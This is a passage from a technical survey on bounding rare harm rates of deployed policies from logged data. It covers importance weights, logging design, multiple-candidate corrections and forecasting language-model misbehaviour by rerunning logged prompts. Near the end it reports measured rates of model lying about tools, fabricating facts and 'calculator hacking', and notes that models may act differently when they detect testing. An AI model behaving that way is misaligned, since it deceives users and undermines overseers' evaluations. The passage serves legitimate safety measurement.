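Another assumption is monotonicity, meaning that the risk never falls as some known quantity, such as a dose or a risk score, rises. The risk of a missing case is then at most the risk of any logged case above it. If the log contains doses of 10 and 30 milligrams, the risk at 30 is an upper bound on the risk at 20, but only a lower bound on the risk at 40. Logging policies tend to avoid high-risk cases, so monotonicity often gives a lower bound where an upper bound is needed. If the assumption is false, for example because too low a dose leaves a dangerous infection untreated, even the upper bound at 20 may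 be too low.

A third option is to trust a model that predicts harm. The doubly robust estimator then uses the model's predictions for the missing contexts but has no outcomes to correct them with. If the model predicts a risk of 0.1% there and the true risk is 10%, the estimated harm rate will be too low by about 0.02 × 0.099, or 0.2 percentage points, however large the log. Adding the model's prediction to the exact bound would give a nominal 95% bound of about 0.0030 for this log, but bounds computed this way could fall below the true harm rate in as many as 36% of logs.

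The risk is greater if the designers used the same model to build the target policy. Suwandi observes that a planner can favor situations where its model is too optimistic. Similarly, a policy that minimizes predicted harm will tend to choose actions whose danger the model underestimates.

A weaker but safer claim is that harm is impossible in some contexts. Bottou and colleagues show how to tighten the inner interval by using outcome limits that vary by context. For instance, if nine tenths of the missing requests involve no payment, those requests cannot cause payment fraud, so the allowance for missing requests falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

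### Newly added actions

A new action does not appear in the log in any context, so the analyst cannot estimate its harm rate from similar contexts. The analyst has to infer the rate from other actions or from other places where the action is already in use.

London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, studied predictions based on other actions. They show that the doubly robust estimator's bias comes only from prediction errors on the new actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. To limit these errors, they use results from domain adaptation, which studies how well a model trained on one type of data works on another. The limit is the sum of the following terms:

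- the model's average error on the log
- a measure of how differently models of this type can behave on the logged and target actions
- the lowest combined error that any model of this type could achieve on both sets of actions
- allowances for the model's complexity and for sampling noise

The analyst can estimate the difference in behaviour without any outcomes for the new actions, but the lowest combined error depends on those actions' true risk, which is unknown. The limit is also too loose for rare harm, because at 95% confidence the sampling term alone is √(ln(20)/(2n)) for n requests, or about 0.4 percentage points for 100,000 requests.

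Data from elsewhere may be more useful. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* proposes combining logs from several hospitals, countries or groups of users. The method, COPE, groups similar places together and divides an action's effect into a part common to the group and a part specific to each place. It estimates the common part from all the group's logs using importance weights, and the specific part with a model fitted to the target's own log. COPE can therefore evaluate an action that the target hospital has never tried, as long as another hospital in the group has tried it.

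COPE is unbiased if the model's prediction errors are, on average, the same in the target hospital as in the rest of its group. In tests on data from a real recommendation system, it was more accurate than existing estimators, particularly when the target had little data and many untried actions. Those tests measured the error of the estimates, not the coverage of a bound. The researchers group places by average reward, which may work poorly for rare harm because two hospitals with almost no recorded harm can still have very different patients.

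Data from another hospital can tighten the harm bound even if the two hospitals' risks are only loosely related. Suppose a target policy takes a new action in 2% of requests, and another hospital has used that action 1,000 times without harm. The 95% upper bound on the action's risk at that hospital is 0.0030. If the operator can justify assuming that the risk is at most ten times as high in the target hospital, the action adds 0.0006 to the harm bound, instead of the 0.02 it would add without that assumption.

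### Choosing the logging probabilities

An operator who can still change the logging policy may not need these assumptions. If the policy had taken the action with 1% probability in the missing contexts too, the log would have contained about 20 more uses of the action. With no harm among them, the upper bound would have been 0.0030 instead of 0.023.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask which logging probabilities give the most accurate estimate for a fixed number of requests. For a harm rate, this means minimizing E[w²Y]. In a single context, the quantity to minimize is

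Σₐ π(a)² q(a) / h(a), subject to Σₐ h(a) = 1

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so π(a)²q(a)/h(a)² must be equal for all actions with a positive π(a)²q(a). This gives

h(a) ∝ π(a) √q(a)

The logging policy should therefore favour actions that the target policy takes often and actions that are likely to cause harm. If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, the best logging policy is the target policy itself. The new policy in the example does this, so the most informative experiment would be to deploy it.

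Douglas and colleagues write about rewards, such as whether a user plays a recommended song. They prove that their optimal logging policy earns at least as much reward as the target policy, and they present this result as a side benefit. If the outcome is harm, the same theorem means that the optimal logging policy causes at least as much harm as the target policy.

The extra harm can be large. Suppose the target policy takes action A in 98% of requests and action B in 2%, and that A causes harm 0.1% of the time and B 10%. The harm rate is 0.298%. The standard errors below are percentages of this rate, for a log of 100,000 requests:

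| Logging policy | Share of B | Standard error | Harms during logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1% | 21% | 110 |
| Same as the target policy | 2% | 5.8% | 298 |
| Minimum variance | 17% | 3.9% | 1,778 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 4.7% | 5,050 |

The minimum-variance design reduces the standard error by about a third compared with running the target policy, but it causes six times as much harm.

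For a given expected number of harms during logging, no logging policy gives the inverse-propensity estimate a smaller standard error than the target policy itself does. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[w²Y] × E[Y] is at least E[wY]², where the averages are over the log. If the logging policy is expected to cause H harms, the standard error is therefore at least about 1/√H of the harm rate. An operator who wants a standard error of 10% of the harm rate should expect at least 100 harms during logging under any design, although better randomization can reduce the number of requests needed.

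The optimal formula also requires the risks q(a), which are unknown. If the operator knows the target policy but nothing about the risks, Douglas and colleagues show that running the target policy minimizes the worst-case error. If the operator knows neither, the best choice is to pick actions uniformly at random. For several candidate policies, they replace π(a) in the formula with the square root of the average of π(a)² over the candidates.

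Estimated risks can make the design worse. An action with no recorded harm has an estimated risk of zero, so the formula would give it no logging probability at all, and the new log would have a gap just where the old one was thin. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling each estimate part of the way towards the average for its context. The fraction is

1 − Cov(q̂, Y) / Var(q̂)

calculated on data that the analyst did not use to fit the estimates. When harm is rare, the estimates are mostly noise, so this fraction will often be close to 1. All the actions then have about the same estimated risk, and the design is nearly the same as running the target policy.

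Their simulations show how much the choice of logging policy can affect the accuracy of reward estimates. In one with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 observations from a policy that favoured promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations from uniform logging. In another, the most accurate estimates came from policies that left out many actions, because the lower variance outweighed the bias. That trade-off is unsuitable for a safety certificate, because leaving out some of the target policy's actions makes its harm rate look lower than it is.

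### The harm caused by exploration

By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3/u trials without harm to certify with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below u. If the true risk were u, that many trials would cause about three harms on average, whether u is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

The operator can limit the harm from these trials by stopping at the first harm, since the certificate requires a record without any. An action with a risk of u would then cause one harm in 95% of cases and none in the rest. An action with a tenth of that risk would complete the trials without harm about 74% of the time. The operator could also continue after a harm, but would then need more trials and would risk more harm.

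Trials add less harm if the current policy also causes harm, because each trial replaces one of its decisions. If the current action has a risk of 0.1% and the new one has a risk of 0.2%, 3,000 trials would cause six harms instead of three. Bottou and colleagues measured the effect of randomizing thresholds on Bing by comparing the results with those of the unmodified system, which ran on a separate slice of traffic. Randomization slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Even when the average effect is this small, a few people could still be seriously harmed.

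Exploring more slowly spreads the same number of trials, and the same expected harm, over more requests. The advantage is that reports of harm have time to arrive before many more people are exposed.

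## How much data a safety certificate needs, with one policy or many

The rule of three gives the number of trials an operator needs when none of them causes harm. But even a safe policy occasionally causes harm, and operators often choose among several candidate policies. Both increase the data a certificate requires, and discarding the wrong part of the log can increase it far more.

### False certificates and inconclusive results

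A procedure certifies a policy when the upper bound on its harm rate is at most the tolerated rate u, and is otherwise inconclusive. This procedure can go wrong in two ways. It can issue a false certificate, which approves a policy whose harm rate is above u. The coverage guarantee limits the probability of this to α. It can also be inconclusive about a safe policy, and the coverage guarantee doesn't limit how often that happens. The probability of certifying a safe policy is called the procedure's power. Bourigault and Bourigault set a minimum for power as well as a maximum for the probability of a false certificate.

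### One policy

Suppose the maximum weight W is 100, as in the example, and the operator tolerates a harm rate of 0.001. If the log contains no relevant harm, the exact 95% upper bound is about 3W/n, so the operator needs

n = 3W/u = 300,000 requests

The example log has only 100,000 requests and gives a bound of 0.0030, so the result is inconclusive. A safety certificate based on the empirical-Bernstein bound would need about 860,000 requests without a relevant harm.

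This is the best case, and a safe policy may not achieve it. If the true harm rate is 0.0005, half the tolerated rate, a log of 300,000 requests should contain 1.5 relevant harms on average, and it contains none only 22% of the time. A larger log lets the operator certify the policy despite some relevant harms. The table shows the log size at which the exact bound is still 0.001 after a given number of them, and how often a policy would pass:

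| Relevant harms allowed | Requests needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.0001 | At 0.0005 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 92% | 31% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | over 99% | 57% | 5% |
| 17 | 2.55 million | over 99% | 90% | 5% |

The operator has to choose the log size in advance, or accept the looser bound of a confidence sequence.

The required log size depends strongly on the safety margin γ, which is the tolerated rate minus the true one. At the tolerated rate, the expected number of relevant harms is nu/W, with a standard deviation of about √(nu/W). A safe policy's expected number is lower by nγ/W. To tell the two apart, the difference has to be a few standard deviations, so n must be of the order of

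W u / γ²

Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. At a true rate of 0.0009, the operator would need about 82 million requests for a 90% chance of a certificate, so in practice a policy that is barely safe enough is almost impossible to certify from a log like this.

### Choosing among several policies

Operators often test many candidates on the same log and deploy one that passes. Suppose each of 32 candidates always takes a different action, and the logging policy chose each of these actions with probability 1%. All 32 have a harm rate just above 0.001. In a log of 300,000 requests, each candidate has about a 5% chance of showing no relevant harm, but the chance that at least one of them shows none is about 81%. An operator who tested every candidate at 95% confidence would therefore deploy an unsafe policy in about four out of five such logs.

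The standard correction is to split the error probability α equally among the K candidates, testing each at level α/K. The probability that any of the K bounds is too low is then at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, which is α. This union bound holds even if the candidates share actions or their estimates are correlated. The operator can then choose among the certified policies on any grounds, such as usefulness or cost.

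The correction requires relatively little extra data because the log size grows only with the logarithm of K. If the log contains no relevant harm, the required size is W ln(K/α)/u requests. In the example, that is about 650,000 requests for 32 candidates, 990,000 for a thousand and 1.7 million for a million.

Picking the policy with the lowest estimated harm rate is much riskier, because it favours the actions we know least about. An action that appears only ten times in the log will almost certainly have an estimated harm rate of zero. Kuzborskij and colleagues warn that ranking policies by these estimates can lead to dramatic losses. They instead ranked policies by their guaranteed bounds, which penalize poorly explored actions.

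Bourigault and Bourigault tested the effect of ignoring selection in a simulation with 32 unsafe candidates. A rule that did not correct for the number of candidates or for tuning falsely certified a policy in about 10% of logs, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. That is much lower than the 81% in the calculation above, probably because the simulated bound was already loose. With both corrections, the rule produced no false certificates.

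The researchers found much higher rates of false certification when they applied a tighter bound to RouterBench, a public dataset that records how well five language models answered 36,481 prompts and what each answer cost. The candidates were routers, which are rules for choosing the model that answers each request, and exceeding a cost budget stood in for harm. The researchers built sets of routers that exceeded the budget slightly too often. A betting bound without the correction for selection falsely certified one of them in 26% of logs with 32 routers, 67% with 128 and 100% with 1,024. A normal interval did so in every log. The highest rate for any valid method was 0.8%.

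### Splitting the log

An analyst can avoid the union bound by choosing a policy on one half of the log and certifying it on the other. The second half played no part in the choice, so the certificate needs no correction for the number of policies compared.

When no relevant harm occurs, splitting the log doubles the amount of data required, while a union bound over K candidate policies multiplies it by ln(K/α)/ln(1/α). At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the two methods need the same amount of data for 20 candidates, which suggests that splitting should be better for longer lists.

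In practice, splitting needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as much data as the full-sample version of the same bound in the simulations, and 6.6 to 11 times as much on RouterBench. With only half the data, the selection step often picked a router just under the budget, with too small a margin for the other half of the data to certify it. At intermediate log sizes, the certification rate stayed near 40% even as the log grew. The union bound lets the analyst test every candidate on all the data, so one with a comfortable margin can still pass.

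### Policies designed on the same log

The union bound requires the list of candidates to be independent of the log used to certify them. Designers can use older data to create the list, but if they train a policy on the certification log, the correction has to cover every policy that the training could have produced.

Bourigault and Bourigault construct an example where the usual checks on the weights can't detect the problem. Take 10,000 actions, each of which causes harm 10% of the time, and a logging policy that chooses among them uniformly. Each of 10,000 candidate policies always takes a different action. In a log of 10,000 requests, about a third of the actions appear exactly once and without harm. Suppose the operator deploys a policy that picks at random among those actions. Its estimated harm rate is zero, its average weight is exactly 1 and its largest weight is only about 3, but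 its true harm rate is 10%.

For randomized mixtures like this one, they provide a bound that remains valid even when the mixture is chosen using the log. It replaces ln K with a measure of how far the selected mixture is from one chosen in advance. It also uses the maximum weight over the original candidates, which is 10,000 here and rightly makes the bound too loose to be useful.

### A limit on what any method can do

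Bourigault and Bourigault also ask how the required log size depends on what the operator stores. A monitoring system might keep only w(1 − Y), the quantity that estimates the safe rate, for each request and each candidate policy. They call this a weighted indicator, and it equals the importance weight after a safe outcome and zero after a harmful one.

Their theorem, from October 2026, covers problems like the example, with K candidates that each always take their own action and a logging policy that chooses each of these actions with probability 1/W. In one scenario, every candidate has a harm rate of u + γ, so none is safe. In the others, exactly one candidate has a rate of u − γ. The procedure must certify the safe candidate with high probability when there is one, and limit false certificates to α in every scenario. For a fixed power, the number of requests it needs is of the order of

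- W u ln(K/α) / γ² with the full log
- W (1 − u) ln(K/α) / γ² with only the weighted safe-outcome indicators

The second requirement is (1 − u)/u times the first, or 999 times at a tolerated rate of 0.001.

The proof bounds how much one log entry can help distinguish the scenarios, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The divergence per entry is at most 16γ²/(Wu) with the full log and at most 8γ²/(W(1 − u)) with only the indicators. Any procedure with the required error rates needs a total divergence that includes one term for confidence and another of about ln K for finding the safe candidate among K. Dividing this total by the per-entry bound gives the minimum log size. With either kind of log, the empirical-Bernstein bounds achieve this minimum up to constant factors.

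In the example, a log of 2.55 million requests from the logging policy should contain about 25,500 relevant entries. A policy at the tolerated rate would cause about 25 relevant harms, and one at half that rate about 13, which is a clear difference. The expected number of safe outcomes also differs by only about 13, but the actual number is around 25,480 and varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 159. To detect the difference from safe outcomes alone, the operator would need about 3.4 billion requests.

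Bounding harm through safe outcomes can be much looser than bounding it directly, as shown in an earlier section. The theorem is stronger than this result because it covers every procedure that uses only these indicators, including one that analyses all the candidates together, so a better inequality can't remove the penalty.

The theorem shows how the required log size scales, but its constants are too loose for planning. For 32 candidates at u = 0.001 and γ = 0.0005, it shows only that a 90% chance of a certificate takes between 61,000 and 92 million requests. The simulations are a better guide. In them, the exact binomial bound needed a little over 2 times W u ln(K/α)/γ² requests, and the empirical-Bernstein bound needed 4.4 to 5.4 times W u ln(K/α)/γ². For the 32 candidates above, the exact binomial bound would need about 5.5 million requests.

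### Two actions and four requests

For example, a logging policy might choose between actions A and B with equal probability. If the candidates are "always A" and "always B", every weight is 0 or 2. For each request, the operator stores a pair of indicators, one per candidate. A safe outcome after A gives (2, 0), and a safe outcome after B gives (0, 2). Harm gives (0, 0) after either action, so the stored pair doesn't show which action caused it.

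Suppose the stored record is (2, 0), (0, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0). At least two different logs could have produced it:

| | Uses of A and B | Safe outcomes | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First log | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Second log | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |

Action A caused both harms in the first log, and action B caused both in the second. The record contains the total number of harms but not which action caused them, and the operator needs to know which action caused them to choose between the candidates.

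Storing how often the logging policy took each action solves the problem. These counts depend only on the logging policy's random choices, so on their own they contain no information about risk. But subtracting the number of safe outcomes for each action from its count gives the number of harms. Bourigault and Bourigault prove that, when outcomes are binary and each candidate has its own action, the action counts and safe-outcome counts together contain all the log's information about the actions' risks.

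### Storing two more totals

When the weights vary, action counts are not enough. The operator can instead keep the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate. Together with the corresponding totals for safe outcomes, they give the totals for harm:

Σ wY = Σ w − Σ w(1 − Y)

Σ w²Y = Σ w² − Σ w²(1 − Y)

The analyst needs only these to compute the mean and variance in the direct empirical-Bernstein bound. The result is the same as with the full log.

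For the example log, an empirical-Bernstein bound computed from the safe-outcome totals is 0.094. The sum of all the weights is 100,000 and the sum of their squares is 10 million. Both equal the totals for safe outcomes, so the differences are zero and the direct bound is 0.0086. Using these two additional sums lowers the bound by a factor of about eleven and requires no new requests.

The operator has to save these totals before deleting the individual entries. The totals apply only to candidates on the list at the time, because a policy proposed later has different weights. Betting bounds generally also need the order of the entries, which totals don't preserve.

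### Conditions of the theorem

The penalty applies only to procedures that use nothing but the weighted safe-outcome indicators. Empirical likelihood and MOPE also use the weights themselves, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem is about the effect of storing only these indicators, and Bourigault and Bourigault say their experiments don't establish how often real systems do that.

The penalty also depends on the logging policy. If the logging policy always took the relevant action, every request without a safe outcome would be a harm, and the indicators would lose no information. In simulations with one candidate and a tolerated rate of 5%, an exact test on safe outcomes needed as much data as a test with action counts when W was 1. It needed 14 times as much when W was 2, and 21 to 25 times as much when W was 5 or more. The theoretical factor for rare actions is 19.

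The theorem also assumes that K is at most W, that the tolerated rate is at most 50% and that the margin is at most half the tolerated rate. It covers single decisions with known propensities and bounded weights, so it does not apply to policies that make a chain of decisions.

Real candidates usually share actions. An extension covers such candidates when a change in risk that helps one of them helps each of the others less than half as much. The researchers constructed 125 routers with five shared actions that meet this condition. At a tolerated rate of 10%, going from 2 of these routers to all 125 raised the log size required for the empirical-Bernstein bound from 15,400 to 26,500. The number of candidates therefore affects how much data is needed even when they all use the same few actions.

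The extension doesn't cover lists of near-duplicates. When the researchers filled the list of 125 with copies of five routers, the bound needed 26,200 requests, compared with 17,700 for the five alone. The union bound counts every entry on the list, including duplicates, so an operator should remove them before looking at the outcomes.

### Results on RouterBench

Bourigault and Bourigault used 10,944 of the RouterBench prompts to design 32 routers and set the cost budgets. They then drew simulated logs from the other 25,537 prompts. A router passed if at most a tolerated share of its requests would go over budget. The table gives the number of requests needed for a 90% chance of certifying a router at 95% confidence, using empirical-Bernstein bounds:

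| Tolerated share over budget | Direct bound, models logged equally often | Through safe outcomes | Direct bound, one model logged 84% of the time | Through safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 7,300 | 4,400 | 6,500 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 26,700 | 8,600 | 13,700 |
| 1% | 8,600 | over 300,000 | 50,300 | 119,700 |

When the logging policy used each model equally often, the bound through safe outcomes needed 14 times as much data as the direct bound at a tolerated share of 5%. When the logging policy mostly used one model, the ratio fell to less than 2. The logged choices were then closer to those the certified routers would make, so the weights varied less. But the maximum weight rose from 5 to 25, so the direct bound needed more data. An operator can't assume that the full factor of (1 − u)/u will apply to every system.

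The choice of bound also changed which router the operator would deploy. The procedure picked the certified router with the highest estimated quality. If no router passed, it picked a fallback that sent every request to the small model Mistral-7B. With 3,640 logged requests and a tolerated share of 5%, the direct bound certified a router in all 300 simulated logs, and the average quality score was 0.607. The bound through safe outcomes certified a router in only 0.3% of logs, so the operator would almost always have deployed the fallback, with a score of 0.305. The best router that met the budget scored 0.614. The most accurate router overall scored 0.779 but would have gone over budget on more than 90% of requests.

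A betting bound that also used the weights did about as well as the best direct bound. This fits the theorem's explanation that the penalty comes from the missing weight information.

These tolerated shares are 10 to 100 times the 0.1% harm rate considered here, and W was only 5 with equal logging. When the margin is a fixed fraction of the tolerated rate u, the direct requirement grows in proportion to W/u. Scaling the last row to u = 0.001 and W = 100 gives about 1.7 million requests.

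### Bounds on the whole range of outcomes

A certificate bounds how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. If harm varies in severity, as financial losses do, an operator may want to bound the probability of exceeding each of many thresholds. Earlier work approached this by bounding the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the outcome is at or below each possible value.

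*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* builds such a bound from confidence intervals on the cumulative distribution at a limited number of thresholds, dividing the error probability among them. A cumulative distribution never decreases, so a lower limit at one threshold also applies at every higher one, and an upper limit applies at every lower one. Together, these limits form a band that contains the whole distribution with the stated probability. The analyst can then bound the mean, a percentile or the average of the worst outcomes by finding its most extreme value among the distributions inside the band, and all these bounds hold at once with that same probability.

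Adding thresholds raises the bound only a little if the analyst directly bounds the probability of exceeding each one. With ten levels of severity and no relevant harm at any level, the exact bound for the example log rises from 0.0030 to 0.0053. But the published method uses weighted outcomes at or below each threshold, so it bounds harm indirectly, from the safe outcomes. In experiments with that method, bounds that depend heavily on the tails took more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

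Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, proved the first error limit for contextual bandits that holds at every threshold simultaneously. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimated distribution is never further from the true one than

4W ln(4/α)/n + 2√( 2E[w²] ln(4/α)/n )

For the example log, this limit on the error is 0.20. It is the same at every threshold, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where estimates vary most, and is far too wide for rare events. For the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, the limit is 20 times as large, or 4, which is useless when outcomes range from 0 to 1.

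The variation between thresholds can also be an advantage. Huang, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that estimating the probability of exceeding a threshold works best when the threshold is high, and estimating the probability of staying at or below it works best when it is low. At each threshold they used whichever estimate had the lower sample variance, and they gave empirical-Bernstein bounds for both. Bourigault and Bourigault credit them with the direct bound that the two extra totals recover. The 2026 theorem adds the proof that no procedure can match that bound from the safe-outcome indicators alone.

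The 2022 article also proves that, once the log is large enough, no method for estimating the whole outcome distribution can guarantee an average error smaller than a constant times √(E[w²]/n). The error here is the largest at any threshold, under the least favourable distribution, so the result is consistent with the much tighter exact bound of 0.0030. An operator who needs a certificate for one rare harm should bound that harm directly instead of deriving the bound from a band for all outcomes.

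Wan and colleagues extended the distribution bounds to hold for every policy in a large or infinite class, so the analyst can search the class using the same log. Their bound replaces ln K with the class's Natarajan dimension, which is the largest number of contexts in which the class's policies can choose between two actions independently in each context. They prove that a policy chosen with this bound approaches the best one in the class at nearly the fastest possible rate. The constants are much too large for rare harm. Even with two actions and a dimension of 1, the published formula gives an error of about 4 for the example log, and any value above 1 is uninformative.

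## Logs from language-model systems

In a log from a language-model system, the action might be the choice of a model, the whole text of a reply, or one step in a long series of messages and tool calls. The importance weights depend on which of these the analyst treats as the action, and for long texts they vary so much that the bounds become useless.

### Choosing among a few models or settings

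If a new policy only changes which model, system prompt or safety filter handles each request, that choice is the action and the standard bounds apply. The text the model writes is an outcome of the action, like a patient's reaction to a drug, so the bounds don't require its probability. The example log, with its exact bound of 0.0030, could come from a company that sends a random 1% of its traffic to a new model. The routers certified on RouterBench were also policies of this kind.

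The choice of model has to be random for the bound to hold, but many services let users pick the model themselves. Suppose 20% of requests are risky, and the new model causes harm in 1% of those and in none of the others. Its harm rate would be 0.2% if it handled every request. If users with risky requests pick it only a quarter as often as other users, risky requests make up 5.9% of its log. In 5,000 uses it would cause about three harms, which gives a nominal 95% upper bound of 0.16%, below the 0.2% rate across all requests.

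Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomized experiment can solve this problem if the analyst can also rerun each model on recorded contexts. The experiment shows how outcomes depend on the context x and the text m, because chance decided which model wrote the text. Call that average outcome r(x,m). Rerunning model a shows which texts it would write. Its average outcome in context x is then

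q(x,a) = E[r(x,M)], averaged over the texts M that model a writes in context x

This formula doesn't use the log of users' own choices. Adding that log can make the estimate of r more precise but can also bias it. The proof assumes that rerunning a model reproduces its deployed behaviour and that the experiment covers the kinds of text the reruns produce. It also assumes that the outcome depends on the text and not on which model wrote it, and that nothing unrecorded about the user affects the text. The last assumption limits the method to single exchanges, because in a conversation the user's replies influence what the model writes next.

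Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of combining a randomized experiment with a log of users' choices. They used stored summaries of 48 news articles, written by 20 models and scored from 0 to 1, and measured how many points a reader would lose by following each method's recommendation instead of using the best model for the article. With 20 randomized labels and 2,000 logged choices, a method that pooled both sources lost 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomized labels, the experiment alone did slightly better, losing 0.0121. A rare harm would need a far larger experiment, because even if 200 randomized requests end without harm, the upper bound on its rate is still 1.5%. The log can lower that bound only if the analyst assumes a limit on the log's bias.

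### When the action is a whole text

Some operators did not choose randomly between models and have only replies written by the old model. In principle, they can treat each reply as the action and weight it by the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It draws each token from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight of a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T is therefore also a product:

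w = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / h(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Even if every factor is close to 1, the product may not be. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently with a variance of 0.01, so that the two models typically disagree by about 10% on the probability of a token. Over T tokens, the variance of log w is 0.01T. If log w is normally distributed, the condition E[w] = 1 fixes its mean at minus half its variance, and

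E[w²] = e^(0.01T)

For 1,000 tokens this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The last column below shows the share of the new model's replies with weights so large that a log of 100,000 replies would contain only one such reply on average.

| Tokens | E[w²] | Median weight | New model's replies almost missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.61 | 0.05% |
| 300 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 0.0067 | 14% |
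| 2,000 | 490 million | 0.000045 | 58% |

At 1,000 tokens per reply, a log of 100,000 replies has an effective sample size of about five. A direct upper bound on harm requires a maximum weight, W, and lognormal weights have none. Real models' weights do have a maximum, but it is too large to help. If no token's factor could exceed 1.5, W would be 1.5 to the power 1,000, or about 10¹⁷⁶. The bound through safe outcomes requires only E[w²], but its main term for this log is 1.15, which is useless because a harm rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.003 would take about 15 billion replies.

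Overlap can also fail, because many systems never sample the least likely tokens, so any text containing one of them has a propensity of zero. Companies that use a model through another company's interface often can't see the token probabilities.

One common type of policy avoids most of these problems. In best-of-N sampling, the old model writes N replies to each prompt, and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the fact that the weight of a reply then depends only on its rank. If F is the probability that another reply from the old model would score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

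w = N F^(N−1)

The analyst can estimate this weight by sampling more replies to the same prompt, without knowing any token probabilities. The weight is at most N, however long the text is. The estimate is unbiased and also never exceeds N, so random rounding still gives a guaranteed bound. If none of 100,000 logged replies caused harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.00024 for N = 8 and 0.0077 for N = 256.

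Schweisthal and colleagues used normal intervals and checked them in simulations with ordinary rewards. Nominal 95% intervals from weighting alone had 94.0% coverage at N = 8 and 88.7% at N = 256. Doubly robust intervals had 94.7% and 94.0% coverage at the same values of N. If harm were rare, the normal interval's usual failures would return at any N.

### Running the new model on logged prompts

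If a reviewer can recognize harm from the text alone, the operator doesn't need importance weights. The operator can run the new model on the logged prompts, keep the answers inside the company, and have the reviewer count the harmful ones. Every answer then has a weight of 1, so 100,000 answers without harm give an upper bound of 0.00003 on the harm rate, a hundredth of the bound from the example log.

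OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, now uses this method before releasing models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with the current model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 types of bad behaviour. To forecast the rates for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2. They fixed the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, which came from about 700,000 conversations. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

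| Behaviour | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to be useful for planning, but the errors are much larger than chance would explain. If each forecast came from about 200,000 prompts, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, exact 95% upper bounds would have been too low for eight or nine of the 20 behaviours. For calculator hacking, the forecast corresponds to about three cases, which give an upper bound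 of 3.9 per 100,000, but the actual rate was nine times as high. Multiplying every bound by 2.5 would have covered all the behaviours except calculator hacking, but nobody could have known that factor in advance.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and prompts were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the test environment or from chance. The environment was the main source of the largest errors, and changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the environment's effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which differed from the production software and which they have since fixed.

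A much simpler forecast is that the old model's rates will continue. Rerunning the prompts was no better than this forecast on the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance, and it was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. But operators most need to know about large changes, and rerunning the prompts was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

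Rerunning real prompts also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, and a model that can tell might behave differently. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of rerun ones as tests. It labelled nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations as tests.

The number of prompts still limits how rare a behaviour the method can detect. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a sample of 200,000 prompts contained no case of a behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would still be about 1 in 67,000.

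The limit is higher for behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. The audit found none in a sample of 700,000. With the 5% error probability split among the ten possible types, this result rules out new types with rates above about 0.003%, provided that the audit would have detected them.

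Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. Across three models, Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that the public data gave errors about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for other behaviours.

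### Errors in the harm judge

People can't read 100,000 replies quickly, so the judge is usually another language model. Suppose it flags a share s of harmful replies and a share f of harmless ones. If the harm rate is θ, the rate of flagged replies is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

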